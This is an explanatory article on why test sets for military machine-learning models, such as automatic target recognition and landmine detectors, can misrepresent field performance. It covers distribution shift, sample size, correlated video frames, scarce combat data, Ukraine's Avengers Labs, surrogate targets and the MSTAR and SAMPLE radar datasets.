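# Representativeness of Test Data and Distribution Shift in Military AI Evaluation

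## What makes test data representative

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find objects in images and radar returns, and to predict events such as attacks. Before a model enters service, evaluators run it on a test set of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. They use the share of correct answers to forecast how well the model will perform in its operational environment, meaning the places, conditions, sensors, targets and opponents it will meet in use. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test set resembles that environment. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study for the Air Force, states that performance measured on a dataset is valid for operations only if the data represent the conditions of deployment.

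Much of the military work concerns automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects or identifies military objects in sensor data. The sensor is often a daylight camera, which records reflected light. It captures colour and fine detail but sees little after dark or through cloud. Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they work at night, though a tank that has been cold for hours may barely stand out from the ground. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground from radar echoes that a moving platform collects along its path. It works by day or night and through cloud. A vehicle in a SAR image looks like a cluster of bright points whose pattern changes with the viewing angle.

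Models that don't process images face the same problem. An attack predictor learns from records of past incidents, and a suspect-scoring system learns from files on people whom analysts have already classified. Either can go wrong when new cases stop resembling the old ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in cybersecurity data, including data for detecting network intrusions. RAND, which published the study, warns that such divergence can sharply shorten an AI application's useful life.

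### Training, validation and test

A recognition model is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, sometimes hundreds of millions. Developers supply labelled examples, such as an image paired with the word "tank", and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on them. The error rate on these examples, called the in-sample error, is a poor guide to later performance because a model can memorise its training set and perform badly on other data, which engineers call overfitting.

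The usual protection is to set data aside. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for the Pentagon, describes the procedure. Developers withhold some of the training data, typically 10 to 20%, as a validation set and use it to choose among candidate models and settings. Some rotate the split so that each portion serves as validation data once (cross-validation). A separate evaluator then runs the chosen model on a test set that was not used in training or selection. The error on that set estimates the out-of-sample error, which is the model's error rate across the whole range of data it is meant for.

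Repeated evaluation can easily weaken this separation. When a model falls short, its developer revises it and submits it again, and any feedback on the test set can shape the revision. Brown and colleagues consider test data no longer unseen once a developer has held it. They advise using fresh data for the next round or having the developer hand over the model for the evaluator to score in private. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) provides for a fourth dataset, an independent test set that only the testers hold and that shares no examples with the other three. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set.

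Test data that is only partially separated from training data can greatly overstate a model's accuracy. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026), a study of landmine detection from colour images, recounts an earlier drone experiment with a small surface mine, the PFM-1. Accuracy was 99.3% on a test set only partially withheld from training and 71.5% on one withheld completely.

### What the scores measure

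Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is misleading when targets are rare. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that would be 99.99999% accurate but useless because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

Evaluators therefore count different errors separately. Recall is the share of real targets that the model detects, and for the attack predictor above it is zero. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real targets. The false-alarm rate is the number of false detections per non-target or per square kilometre. Precision can be low even when the false-alarm rate is low, because false alarms from a large empty area can outnumber the few real targets detected.

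Most detectors give each output a confidence score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output counts as a detection. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more targets but also raises more false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the mission. A deminer may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one mine, but a crew choosing what to shoot at may not.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to a set of detections, about nine in ten of them are real. Calibration and accuracy can fail together, as they did when the US Air Force tried a missile-recognition model on data from a new viewing angle in 2021.

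### One score, one distribution

All of these figures depend on the distribution behind the test set: how often each kind of input and label occurs in a given setting. Statisticians write it P(x, y), where x is the input, say an image, and y is its right label. A model's true error in that setting is an average over everything the setting could produce:

true error = E[L(f(x), y)]

Here f(x) is the model's answer, E is the average over P(x, y), and the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody can compute this average for a real battlefield. The test score replaces it with an average over n collected examples:

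test error = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that with enough examples the test error approaches the true error, provided that the examples come from the distribution of interest. If they come from a different distribution, the test error approaches the error rate on that distribution just as reliably.

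Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it meets in use. Its types follow from two ways of splitting P(x, y) into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The term P(y | x) is the probability of a label given an input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given its label.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In a military version of this example, brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a picture of a tank is still "tank".

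Prevalence shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a border camera films one tank for every hundred trucks in peacetime and one for every two trucks during an invasion, but the vehicles look the same. Recall for tanks should stay the same, because it is measured only on real tanks, but precision and overall accuracy can change substantially.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, while in the pure case P(x) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) links it to classes that depend on a frame of reference, and "enemy" is such a class. An army whose opponent drives T-72 tanks may train a model to label the T-72 as hostile. If the army lends the model to an ally that also drives T-72s, the same image needs the opposite label.

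The field may also contain a class that is absent from the training data. If an opponent deploys a launcher that appears in no training image, its share P(y) is zero in training but above zero in the field. An ordinary classifier can only choose among the labels it was trained on, so it will label the launcher a truck or a tank. Tamang and colleagues illustrate this with a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. If the test set also lacks the launcher, the score will not reflect the misclassification. Hodge and colleagues treat new classes as label shift, which elsewhere is another name for prevalence shift, while Tamang and colleagues treat them as semantic shift.

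In war, the shifts defined above can occur together. A winter offensive may change the background, the mix of vehicles and their camouflage in the same week. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that when P(x) and P(y | x) change together, a correction designed for one will not deal with the combination.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains that when field inputs never occur in the training distribution, that distribution does not determine P(y | x) for them, so the size of any concept shift on those inputs has no definite value. Deciding whether a move from desert to Arctic involves only covariate shift therefore requires a judgement about the world that cannot be replaced by collecting more desert imagery.

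### An example with desert and snow

Take a model that identifies vehicles correctly in 95% of desert images and 40% of snow images. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two figures, weighted by how much of each terrain it meets. On a test set that is 90% desert:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

In a deployment that is 80% snow:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

Nobody has altered the model. The whole drop of 38.5 percentage points comes from the mix of terrain.

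Measured gaps can be about as wide. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors on images of surrogate landmines in Italy, then tested them on held-back Italian images and on images from the United States. Recall fell for every detector. YOLOv12-Small had the highest recall on the Italian test, but it dropped from 0.847 to 0.397 on the American images, and its precision halved from 0.918 to 0.459. The large version of RF-DETR fell from 0.805 to 0.675, which was the highest recall on the American images. A buyer choosing by Italian recall would have picked YOLOv12-Small, which missed about six in ten mines in the American images, over RF-DETR, which missed about a third.

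For one detector, D-FINE-XLarge, precision rose from 0.911 to 0.978 on the American images while recall fell by more than half, so the detector would have seemed to improve if judged by precision alone. The American images also differed in slope, viewpoint, distance and the appearance of the mines, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss is due to terrain.

### Too few samples, or the wrong ones

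Brown and colleagues distinguish two reasons a test score can differ from performance in the field. A test set with too few samples gives an estimate with high variance, meaning that another draw from the same distribution would give a noticeably different score. If the test set has the wrong mix of samples, the estimate is biased, and it will be off in the same direction however often the evaluator repeats the draw.

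For independent examples, the typical size of the noise in an accuracy figure p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 images from the mostly desert distribution above, that is about 3 percentage points, so repeated tests would mostly land between 83% and 96%. With 10,000 images it is 0.3 points, and the scores would cluster tightly around 89.5%. The figure in the snowy deployment is still 51%. The two faults add up in a simple way:

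expected squared error of the estimate = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

More data of the same kind shrinks only the second term. It may even do harm, because narrow error bars make a wrong number look trustworthy. (The formula is also generous to video. A thousand frames of one parked tank are nowhere near a thousand independent examples.)

Unlike noise, which makes scores vary from one sample to the next, bias is not visible in the test results. Brown and colleagues say that when evaluators have misjudged which inputs will occur or how often, the direction of the bias is unknown and its size is hard to quantify. Reporting performance on subsets partly addresses this problem. An evaluator who knows the separate accuracy figures for desert and snow can calculate the accuracy for any mix of the two, as long as the snow in the test resembles the snow in the field. Each subset then needs enough samples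 of its own. A test set of 200 images with 10% snow contains 20 snow images, and the noise on the snow figure is about 11 percentage points.

Reweighting cannot correct for a condition, such as snow, that is missing from the test set entirely. Evaluators may not know which missing conditions to look for. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* that they typically receive a test set but no information about the training data. When that set lacks night or bad weather, a model can look robust and then do poorly in use.

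The Lincoln Laboratory report ends with four recommendations. Evaluators should build test sets with enough variety and enough samples, and keep them separate from the data used in design. They should measure how performance changes under small disturbances of the input, such as blur or noise, including the worst disturbances they can compute for the model. They should also test on data from deliberately shifted distributions, such as data from a new sensor or data containing a threat absent from the training set. In both cases, Brown and colleagues propose plotting the error against the size of the change. They prefer a model whose error rises slowly as the change grows to one with a slightly better score on unchanged data. They had seen many defence evaluations depart from good practice, often leading officials to overestimate what a model could do.

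Variety is probably the hardest of these to supply. The National Academies call data sound if every sample is a legitimate example of an input, and complete if they cover all the inputs that could occur. They consider completeness much harder to achieve. Rare events are difficult to record, and events that have not yet happened can only be simulated. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concludes that militaries cannot always expect an autonomous system to perform as well in real use as it did in testing, and that some failures are inevitable even though nobody can predict what they will be. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which covers defence, adds that testers can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

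## Why labelled combat data are scarce and hard to share

Armed forces record far more than they can turn into test data. US spy planes and satellites collect more raw data every day than the Defense Department could analyse, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists history of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought deep learning to drone footage. A recording becomes a test example only if someone keeps it, gets it to the evaluators and labels it. Many recordings never get through all three steps, and the ones that do are not a random sample of the war.

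### Lost recordings and separate stores

Some military data are not kept. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes how Maven staff tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm. They found that the P-8, the US Navy's submarine-hunting patrol aircraft, wiped its hard drives at the end of each mission. The navy resisted at first, but Maven eventually got P-8 data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from other sources, including port cameras, destroyers, buoys and dhows.

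These substitutes differ from what a P-8 crew sees, because a port camera looks across a harbour while a patrol aircraft looks down on open sea. The extra images enlarged the dataset, but a test set drawn from the whole pool would partly measure how well the model performs on port-camera images. Manson also quotes a defence official who says the United States watches China's armed forces all the time to get training data. Those recordings show how Chinese forces look and move in peacetime.

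Surviving recordings often stay with whoever made them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit of military AI by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Pentagon officials complained that each component of the department develops AI in isolation, which inhibits the sharing of data and tools. The department had 685 AI projects at the time. Officials in its research and engineering office told GAO that the data programmes report as available are typically raw, unlabelled and unusable for AI. An acquisition official wanted new weapon platforms to carry a variety of sensors so that they would collect training data from the start.

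Contracts can also restrict data sharing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies. One was Maven, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for satellite and aerial imagery, now runs. Its officials struggled to decide which data rights to buy before signing a contract. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff, and still wanted more training afterwards. FEMA, the civilian disaster agency, could not share a damage-assessment model's outputs with federal and state partners because it had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract.

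Data rights matter for testing because US government guidance tells agencies to evaluate models on data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble, as closely as possible, the data the model will process in use. This is hard if the vendor holds the only good recordings from the field.

Classification is another barrier. Richard Shultz of Tufts University and General Richard Clarke, who led US Special Operations Command, consider integrating data across classification levels the biggest obstacle to using AI in the field, according to Defense Daily's *Integrating Data Across Classification Levels A Challenge For AI*. In Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, they write that secretive intelligence agencies were reluctant to work with special operations forces. Every step of the data handling also needed a person, and as raids rose to 300 a month, captured documents, drives and phones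 piled up beyond what staff could manage.

A developer without the right clearance can use only the data that the owners can release. Data on the newest enemy equipment and from the best sensors tend to be the most secret, so releasable data probably lean towards older, familiar targets.

### The cost of labels

Labelling is slow, and a single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In September 2024 NGA asked for bids on Sequoia, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over up to seven years and the agency's largest such effort to date (NGA, 2024). Sequoia supports Maven's image models as well as language and other models. NGA posted the full request only on a classified website. A year later it chose Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data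 labeling contract* (2025).

Even spending on that scale leaves some existing data unlabelled. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told GAO that labelling all the data already gathered would be too challenging. They preferred to reward programmes for collecting and storing new data in a standard format that AI systems can use. Someone therefore has to choose which old recordings to label, and that choice affects what the test set contains even if every label is correct.

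The combined effect of these losses is easy to write down. Let s(x, y) be the chance that a recording of input x with label y survives storage, sharing, classification and labelling. The test set then follows a distorted version of the field distribution:

P_test(x, y) ∝ P(x, y) × s(x, y)

If all recordings are equally likely to reach the test set, losses only make it smaller. Suppose instead that 80% of the vehicles in the field are trucks and 20% are new jamming vehicles. If one in ten truck recordings reaches the test set but only one in a hundred jammer recordings does, the jammers' share of the test set is 0.002 / (0.08 + 0.002), or about 2.4%. Collecting ten times as much data through the same channels would not change that share.

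### Ukraine's Avengers Labs

Ukraine has overcome several of these obstacles with Avengers Labs, a platform on which companies train models using footage from the war. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a dataset of 5 million annotated battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. The ministry keeps adding material it considers useful in combat. Most of the data come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, which already gathers video from many units, so the ministry does not have to negotiate for each unit's recordings separately.

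Companies working on their own have had much less data. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found Ukrainian firms training small models on small datasets collected through their own battlefield operations or from social media. The ministry considers it virtually impossible for a private company to build a dataset of comparable scale and quality.

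To join, a company must apply and pass a review. Its owners and managers must have no ties to Russia. The company must not own businesses in Russia, operate in occupied territory, or be under Ukrainian or international sanctions. The full criteria are in Cabinet Resolution No. 310 of March 2026. The first Ukrainian companies have signed licences.

On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a platform where allies could train models on battlefield data without receiving sensitive data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). He said Ukraine had millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights.

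Britain was the first foreign country to join, when President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The text, the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, is not legally binding, starts with pilot projects and leaves each country sovereign over its own data. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*) that Britain may use the Ukrainian data for "decision support and target identification functions". In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. Denmark followed with a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

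*Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how Ukraine restricts British companies' use of its combat data. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay to protect troops who are still fighting. The companies train their models inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset.

Those conditions protect soldiers, but they also affect what a test on the platform can establish. Because of the delay, even the newest available frames show the front as it was some time ago. An outside evaluator who wants to repeat a company's test needs access to the same perimeter. British companies and researchers may use the data for testing as well as training, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). For such a test to be independent, someone has to withhold part of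 the dataset from every company whose model will be tested on it.

### What "70% of targets" means

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine used the dataset to train a detection system that runs inside DELTA and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. In August 2026, the ministry announced that the system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This is a recall figure, and the ministry published it without a false-alarm rate, a description of the test set or an explanation of how it counted.

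False alarms could greatly reduce the system's precision. Suppose one month's 100,000 streams contain 50,000 targets, of which the system finds 35,000. With one false alarm for every ten streams, it also reports 10,000 things that are not targets, and its precision is 35,000 / 45,000, or 78%. With one false alarm per stream, precision is 35,000 / 135,000, or 26%. Recall is 70% in both cases, but in the second about three in four alerts would be wrong.

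Another problem is that nobody has a complete list of "all enemy targets". If analysts counted the targets by watching the same video, their total would not include a well-camouflaged gun that both they and the system missed. If the analysts overlooked a fifth of the targets, and the system missed all of those too, a measured recall of 70% would mean a true recall of 0.8 × 70%, or 56%.

The figure is also an average over tanks, infantry and drones, by day and by night, so a system could reach it by finding nearly every tank and few soldiers. In Antoniuk's report of the claim, the system helps to "identify" about 70% of targets, which is a different task from detecting them. A detector may find a tank but be unable to tell whether it is Russian or Ukrainian.

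### One enemy, one region, mostly drone cameras

The dataset most closely matches a war against Russian forces in eastern Europe, fought with similar drones. Countries such as Britain and Denmark have reason to prepare for such a war. The frames show Russian equipment as crews use and hide it in combat, which peacetime exercises can only imitate.

The match is weaker outside those conditions. The images come from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, so they cannot test a SAR model. Neither government lists ships or submarines among the target types. A country that expects to fight in jungle or desert, or against an army with different vehicles, would have to find its own test data to cover those differences.

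Even within Ukraine the sample is uneven. It contains only what drones filmed where commanders sent them, on flights whose video got through. If jamming cuts a drone's link before it reaches the target, the flight may contribute no useful frames, so the most heavily jammed areas could be underrepresented.

One of the first British projects under the partnership combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases against protesters and spies. Good results at the front would be weak evidence of how often the sensors would raise false alarms at a British base, where nearly everyone who passes the fence is harmless.

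### How many trials a low error rate takes

Five million frames can still yield a small test once an evaluator asks about one kind of target in one condition. Suppose a model makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

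The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would then need more than 470 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back under 1%.

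These numbers apply to each claim separately. Suppose an army wants a 1% bound on the error rate for each of four target types, by day and by night, in three seasons. It has 24 combinations to test and needs about 7,200 error-free trials. Even if the model got all 20 snow images in the earlier example right, its error rate on snow could be as high as 14%.

### Why frames are not independent trials

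The 3/n rule counts independent trials, and video frames are rarely independent. If a drone circles a tank under a camouflage net and the model misses it in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per flight, and r is the correlation between the model's errors on two frames from the same flight. The formula holds because each frame's error is correlated with the errors on the m − 1 other frames from its flight, which makes the variance of the overall error rate 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be for independent frames.

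Suppose a test set has 5,000 frames from 50 flights, with 100 frames per flight and a correlation of r = 0.5 between frames from the same flight. Dividing 5,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 gives an effective sample size of about 99. If the model makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.06% when all frames are treated as independent, but roughly 3% when the effective sample size is used.

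Longer recordings barely increase the effective sample size. Taking 1,000 frames from each of the same 50 flights raises the total to 50,000, but the effective size only goes from 99.0 to 99.9. The effective size can never exceed the number of flights divided by r, which here is 100. To reach an effective size of 300 at 100 frames per flight, the evaluator needs about 152 flights.

By the same arithmetic, if the Ukrainian dataset's 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights and r were 0.5, they would count as about 99,000 independent examples. If they came from 20,000 flights, they would count as about 40,000. Either would be a very large sample, but the ministry has to divide it among target types, seasons and sensors, and can test only on the part it keeps out of training. A rare air defence system that appears on 30 flights would provide at most 60 independent examples, however many frames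 show it.

### Near-duplicates in training and test sets

Correlated frames make a score look more certain than it is. They can also inflate the score itself if developers randomly split frames from the same video between training and test sets, a fault known as leakage. At 25 frames per second, a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves 60 centimetres between frames, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing, the chance that both of a test frame's immediate neighbours are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have at least one nearly identical neighbour in the training set.

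A model can then score well by remembering particular scenes. If it is right on 99% of the frames with a near-twin and on 70% of the others, its test accuracy is:

0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 70% ≈ 97.8%

On a new flight, where no frame has a near-duplicate in the training data, accuracy would be about 70%. The earlier drone experiment with PFM-1 mines showed a gap of about this size. A check for identical files would miss near-duplicates because they differ in a few pixels.

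The usual remedy is to split by flight, so that all frames from one flight go into either the training set or the test set. But two drones may film the same parked tank on the same morning, so a careful evaluator also separates locations and dates, which requires knowing where and when each frame was recorded. If Ukraine's anonymisation removes those details from the Avengers Labs data, the British companies will have to rely on the ministry to make the split.

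## Stand-ins for enemy equipment

Ukraine can film Russian tanks every day, but most other armed forces must prepare for equipment they have rarely recorded. They therefore test on surrogate targets, which are objects, models or images that stand in for the real equipment. In the notation used earlier, a surrogate replaces P(x | y), the distribution of images a real enemy tank would produce, with the distribution for some other object. How much the two distributions differ depends on the sensor.

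### What each stand-in copies

The closest substitute is enemy equipment that a government has captured or bought. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, runs a joint team with the Defense Intelligence Agency that helps find it. The team's fiscal year 2024 report, *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, describes dozens of efforts to acquire foreign systems. Testers use some of these systems directly, and engineers take others apart to design physical or digital copies. Decoys of foreign surface-to-air missile systems were also in demand because they let a test range show a realistic number of threats.

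Even a real vehicle is a sample of one. It may be an old export version, and a friendly crew drives it. Other surrogates copy less, and the gaps differ by sensor:

| Stand-in | Daylight camera | Thermal infrared | Radar | Movement and crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured or bought vehicle | Real shape, perhaps an older version | Real, if the engine runs | Real for that vehicle and its fittings | Real performance, friendly crew |
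| Retired vehicle on a range | Real hull, often with damage or missing parts | Sun-warmed metal, no engine heat | Altered by holes and missing parts | None |
| Friendly vehicle altered to look foreign | Outline and paint | Engine and exhaust of the friendly vehicle | Mostly the friendly vehicle | Moves, but with the wrong speed and handling |
| Inflatable model | Outline and paint | Wrong without added heaters | Wrong without reflective material, and crude with it | None |
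| Scale model | Shape in miniature | None | Close only if the wavelength shrinks too | None |
| Computer-generated image | Whatever the 3D model contains | Whatever the heat model contains | Whatever the reflection model contains | Whatever the programmer scripts |

If testers fit a fibreglass shell shaped like a T-72 over a friendly armoured vehicle, a daylight camera at a drone's usual distance records a fair likeness. Fibreglass blocks thermal infrared, so a thermal camera records a lukewarm shell with the exhaust in the wrong place. Radar waves 3 cm long mostly pass through a thin shell and reflect off the vehicle underneath. A good radar model should therefore classify the target as something other than a T-72, but the test would count that as an error.

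Scale models raise a different difficulty, because the radar wavelength has to be scaled down with the target. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) describes 1,480 radar images of 1.7-metre models of T-64 and T-72 tanks on a turntable. The images were recorded at 13 to 18 GHz while varying the gun, the turret and the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. The resolution suited the size of the models, but the wavelength was too long. A real T-72 is about 7 metres long, or 9.5 with its gun forward, which is four to six times the length of the models. To imitate a 10 GHz aircraft radar looking at a real tank, the laboratory radar would have to work at roughly 40 to 60 GHz.

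### How testers validate a surrogate

Under DOT&E's *Threat Representation Guidance*, each US military service must compare the technical and operational attributes of the real threat with those of the planned stand-in, or surrogate, well before the test. DOT&E monitors the comparison and approves every surrogate through the test plan. The plan should also name any serious limitation caused by poor representation of the threat. For space systems, the guidance sets an order of preference: the real threat, then an accredited surrogate, then an accredited computer model, and as a last resort a "white card", in which an umpire simply announces the attack.

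Digital models of foreign weapons need a further approval. For programmes under DOT&E's oversight, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether the model is valid, according to DOT&E's *M&S for T&E Guidance*. The organisation that runs the operational test then accredits it. The process establishes credibility for only one intended use, so approval of the fibreglass T-72 for camera tests would not cover radar tests.

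The weak point in comparing a stand-in with the real equipment is the choice of attributes. Experts can check length, speed, engine temperature and total radar reflection, but a neural network may rely on an attribute nobody thought to compare, such as a bright point from one hatch.

### The MSTAR collection

The best-known public evidence on how well one vehicle can stand in for another comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US programme of the 1990s. According to Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, MSTAR teams imaged real vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The teams used an airborne radar with one-foot resolution and recorded each vehicle from all sides.

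Nine of the ten vehicle types are Soviet designs: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun and the ZIL-131 truck. The tenth is an American D7 bulldozer.

Researchers score models on MSTAR in two ways. In the first, called the standard operating conditions, they train a model on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on 3,203 taken at 15°. Little else differs between the two sets. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that both show the same individual vehicles, in the same configuration, on the same spots of ground.

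The extended operating conditions deliberately vary other factors, such as the version of the vehicle, the turret position, how much of the vehicle is hidden, or the depression angle, which goes up to 45°. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) justified going further on the grounds that a recogniser that compares new images with measured examples is limited to the situations in its reference data.

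Later researchers used different protocols for testing on MSTAR. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one, so two published scores may come from different tests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that scores on the dataset have reached about 99% and that over half of the studies in the field still use it.

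### Another tank of the same type

MSTAR's public files include eleven individual T-72s. Wise and colleagues list fuel barrels as a difference on five of them and reactive armour as a difference on one. The standard test uses three of the T-72s (serial numbers 132, 812 and S7) and three BMP-2s.

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux used these vehicles to measure what the standard test hides. They took an established neural network that scores about 95% under standard conditions and trained it on measured images of all ten types, but with only one T-72 and one BMP-2. Then they tested it on all three of each, averaging over 100 training runs. The T-72 results were:

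| Trained on | Tested on 132 | Tested on 812 | Tested on S7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 93.1% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| 812 | 72.0% | 96.1% | 72.4% |
| S7 | 70.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |

Accuracy averaged 93.4% on the tank used for training and 71.6% on the other two. For the BMP-2, it fell from 80.5% to 67.7%, although a network trained on one BMP-2 did slightly better on another than on the one it was trained on.

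Fuel barrels alone cannot explain the drop. Wise and colleagues list only 812 of the three tanks as differing in fuel barrels, but a network trained on 132 did just as badly on S7 as on 812. Other fittings, such as side skirts, also vary, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

In the standard test, every T-72 also appears in the training set. In a war almost none would, so for this network 71.6% is a better guide to wartime performance than 93.4%. The figures cover only two vehicle types and one network, so the gap may differ for other models.

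Moving part of a vehicle also changes its radar image, because many bright points come from radar waves that bounce between surfaces. In *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, Jones and Bhanu (2001) compared real radar images of a T-72 with its turret straight ahead and turned by 45°, and did the same for a ZSU-23-4. Only 16.5% of the 40 strongest bright points stayed in the same pixel, though 56.5% stayed within one pixel. In simulated images of three tanks and a missile launcher, 48% stayed in exactly the same place. The comparison is rough because the simulations used different turret angles and mostly finer resolution, but a developer with only simulated images would have expected the bright points to move less.

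Jones and Bhanu then built a recogniser that tolerated shifts of one pixel and also compared the strength of the points. Using reference images with the turret straight, it correctly identified all 192 images with the turret turned. However, it had only two vehicles to choose between, and the reference images showed the same two individual vehicles.

### SAMPLE and the gap between simulated and measured images

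Simulation can produce images of more vehicle variants than anyone could assemble for a field test. A program calculates how radar waves would reflect from a 3D model of the vehicle and forms an image from the result. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to study how such images differ from real ones. The public part pairs 1,345 measured images with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. Five of its ten vehicle types are also in the standard MSTAR test, and the other five are American.

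SAMPLE's makers matched the 3D models to photographs from the measurement campaign, checking hatches and equipment at a scale of about 3 cm, the radar's wavelength. Their paper, *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, reports near-perfect accuracy for a network trained and tested on measured images, but far lower accuracy for one trained only on simulated images. In 2021 Inkawhich and colleagues found that a plain network trained on the simulated images averaged 64% accuracy. They raised this to 91% by adding noise and using other techniques against overfitting, and to almost 95% by also averaging the predictions of several networks.

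Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux argued that these scores depended on an unrealistically close match between the measured and simulated images. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and colleagues undid the shift and added measured images of other T-72s and BMP-2s. The best average accuracy fell from 91% to 49%. Training with randomly shifted images raised it only to 66%.

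They also simulated the ten MSTAR types using 3D models from the internet, which is closer to what an army would have for an unfamiliar enemy vehicle. The models contained many mistakes. The bulldozer's blade was off the ground, the T-62's fuel barrel was too high, and the simulator treated a log on the back of the ZSU-23-4 as metal. The techniques that had worked on SAMPLE reached at most 54% accuracy on measured MSTAR images. The team raised this to 75% by randomly varying the background, noise, resolution and position during training, and by adding small disturbances designed to mislead the network.

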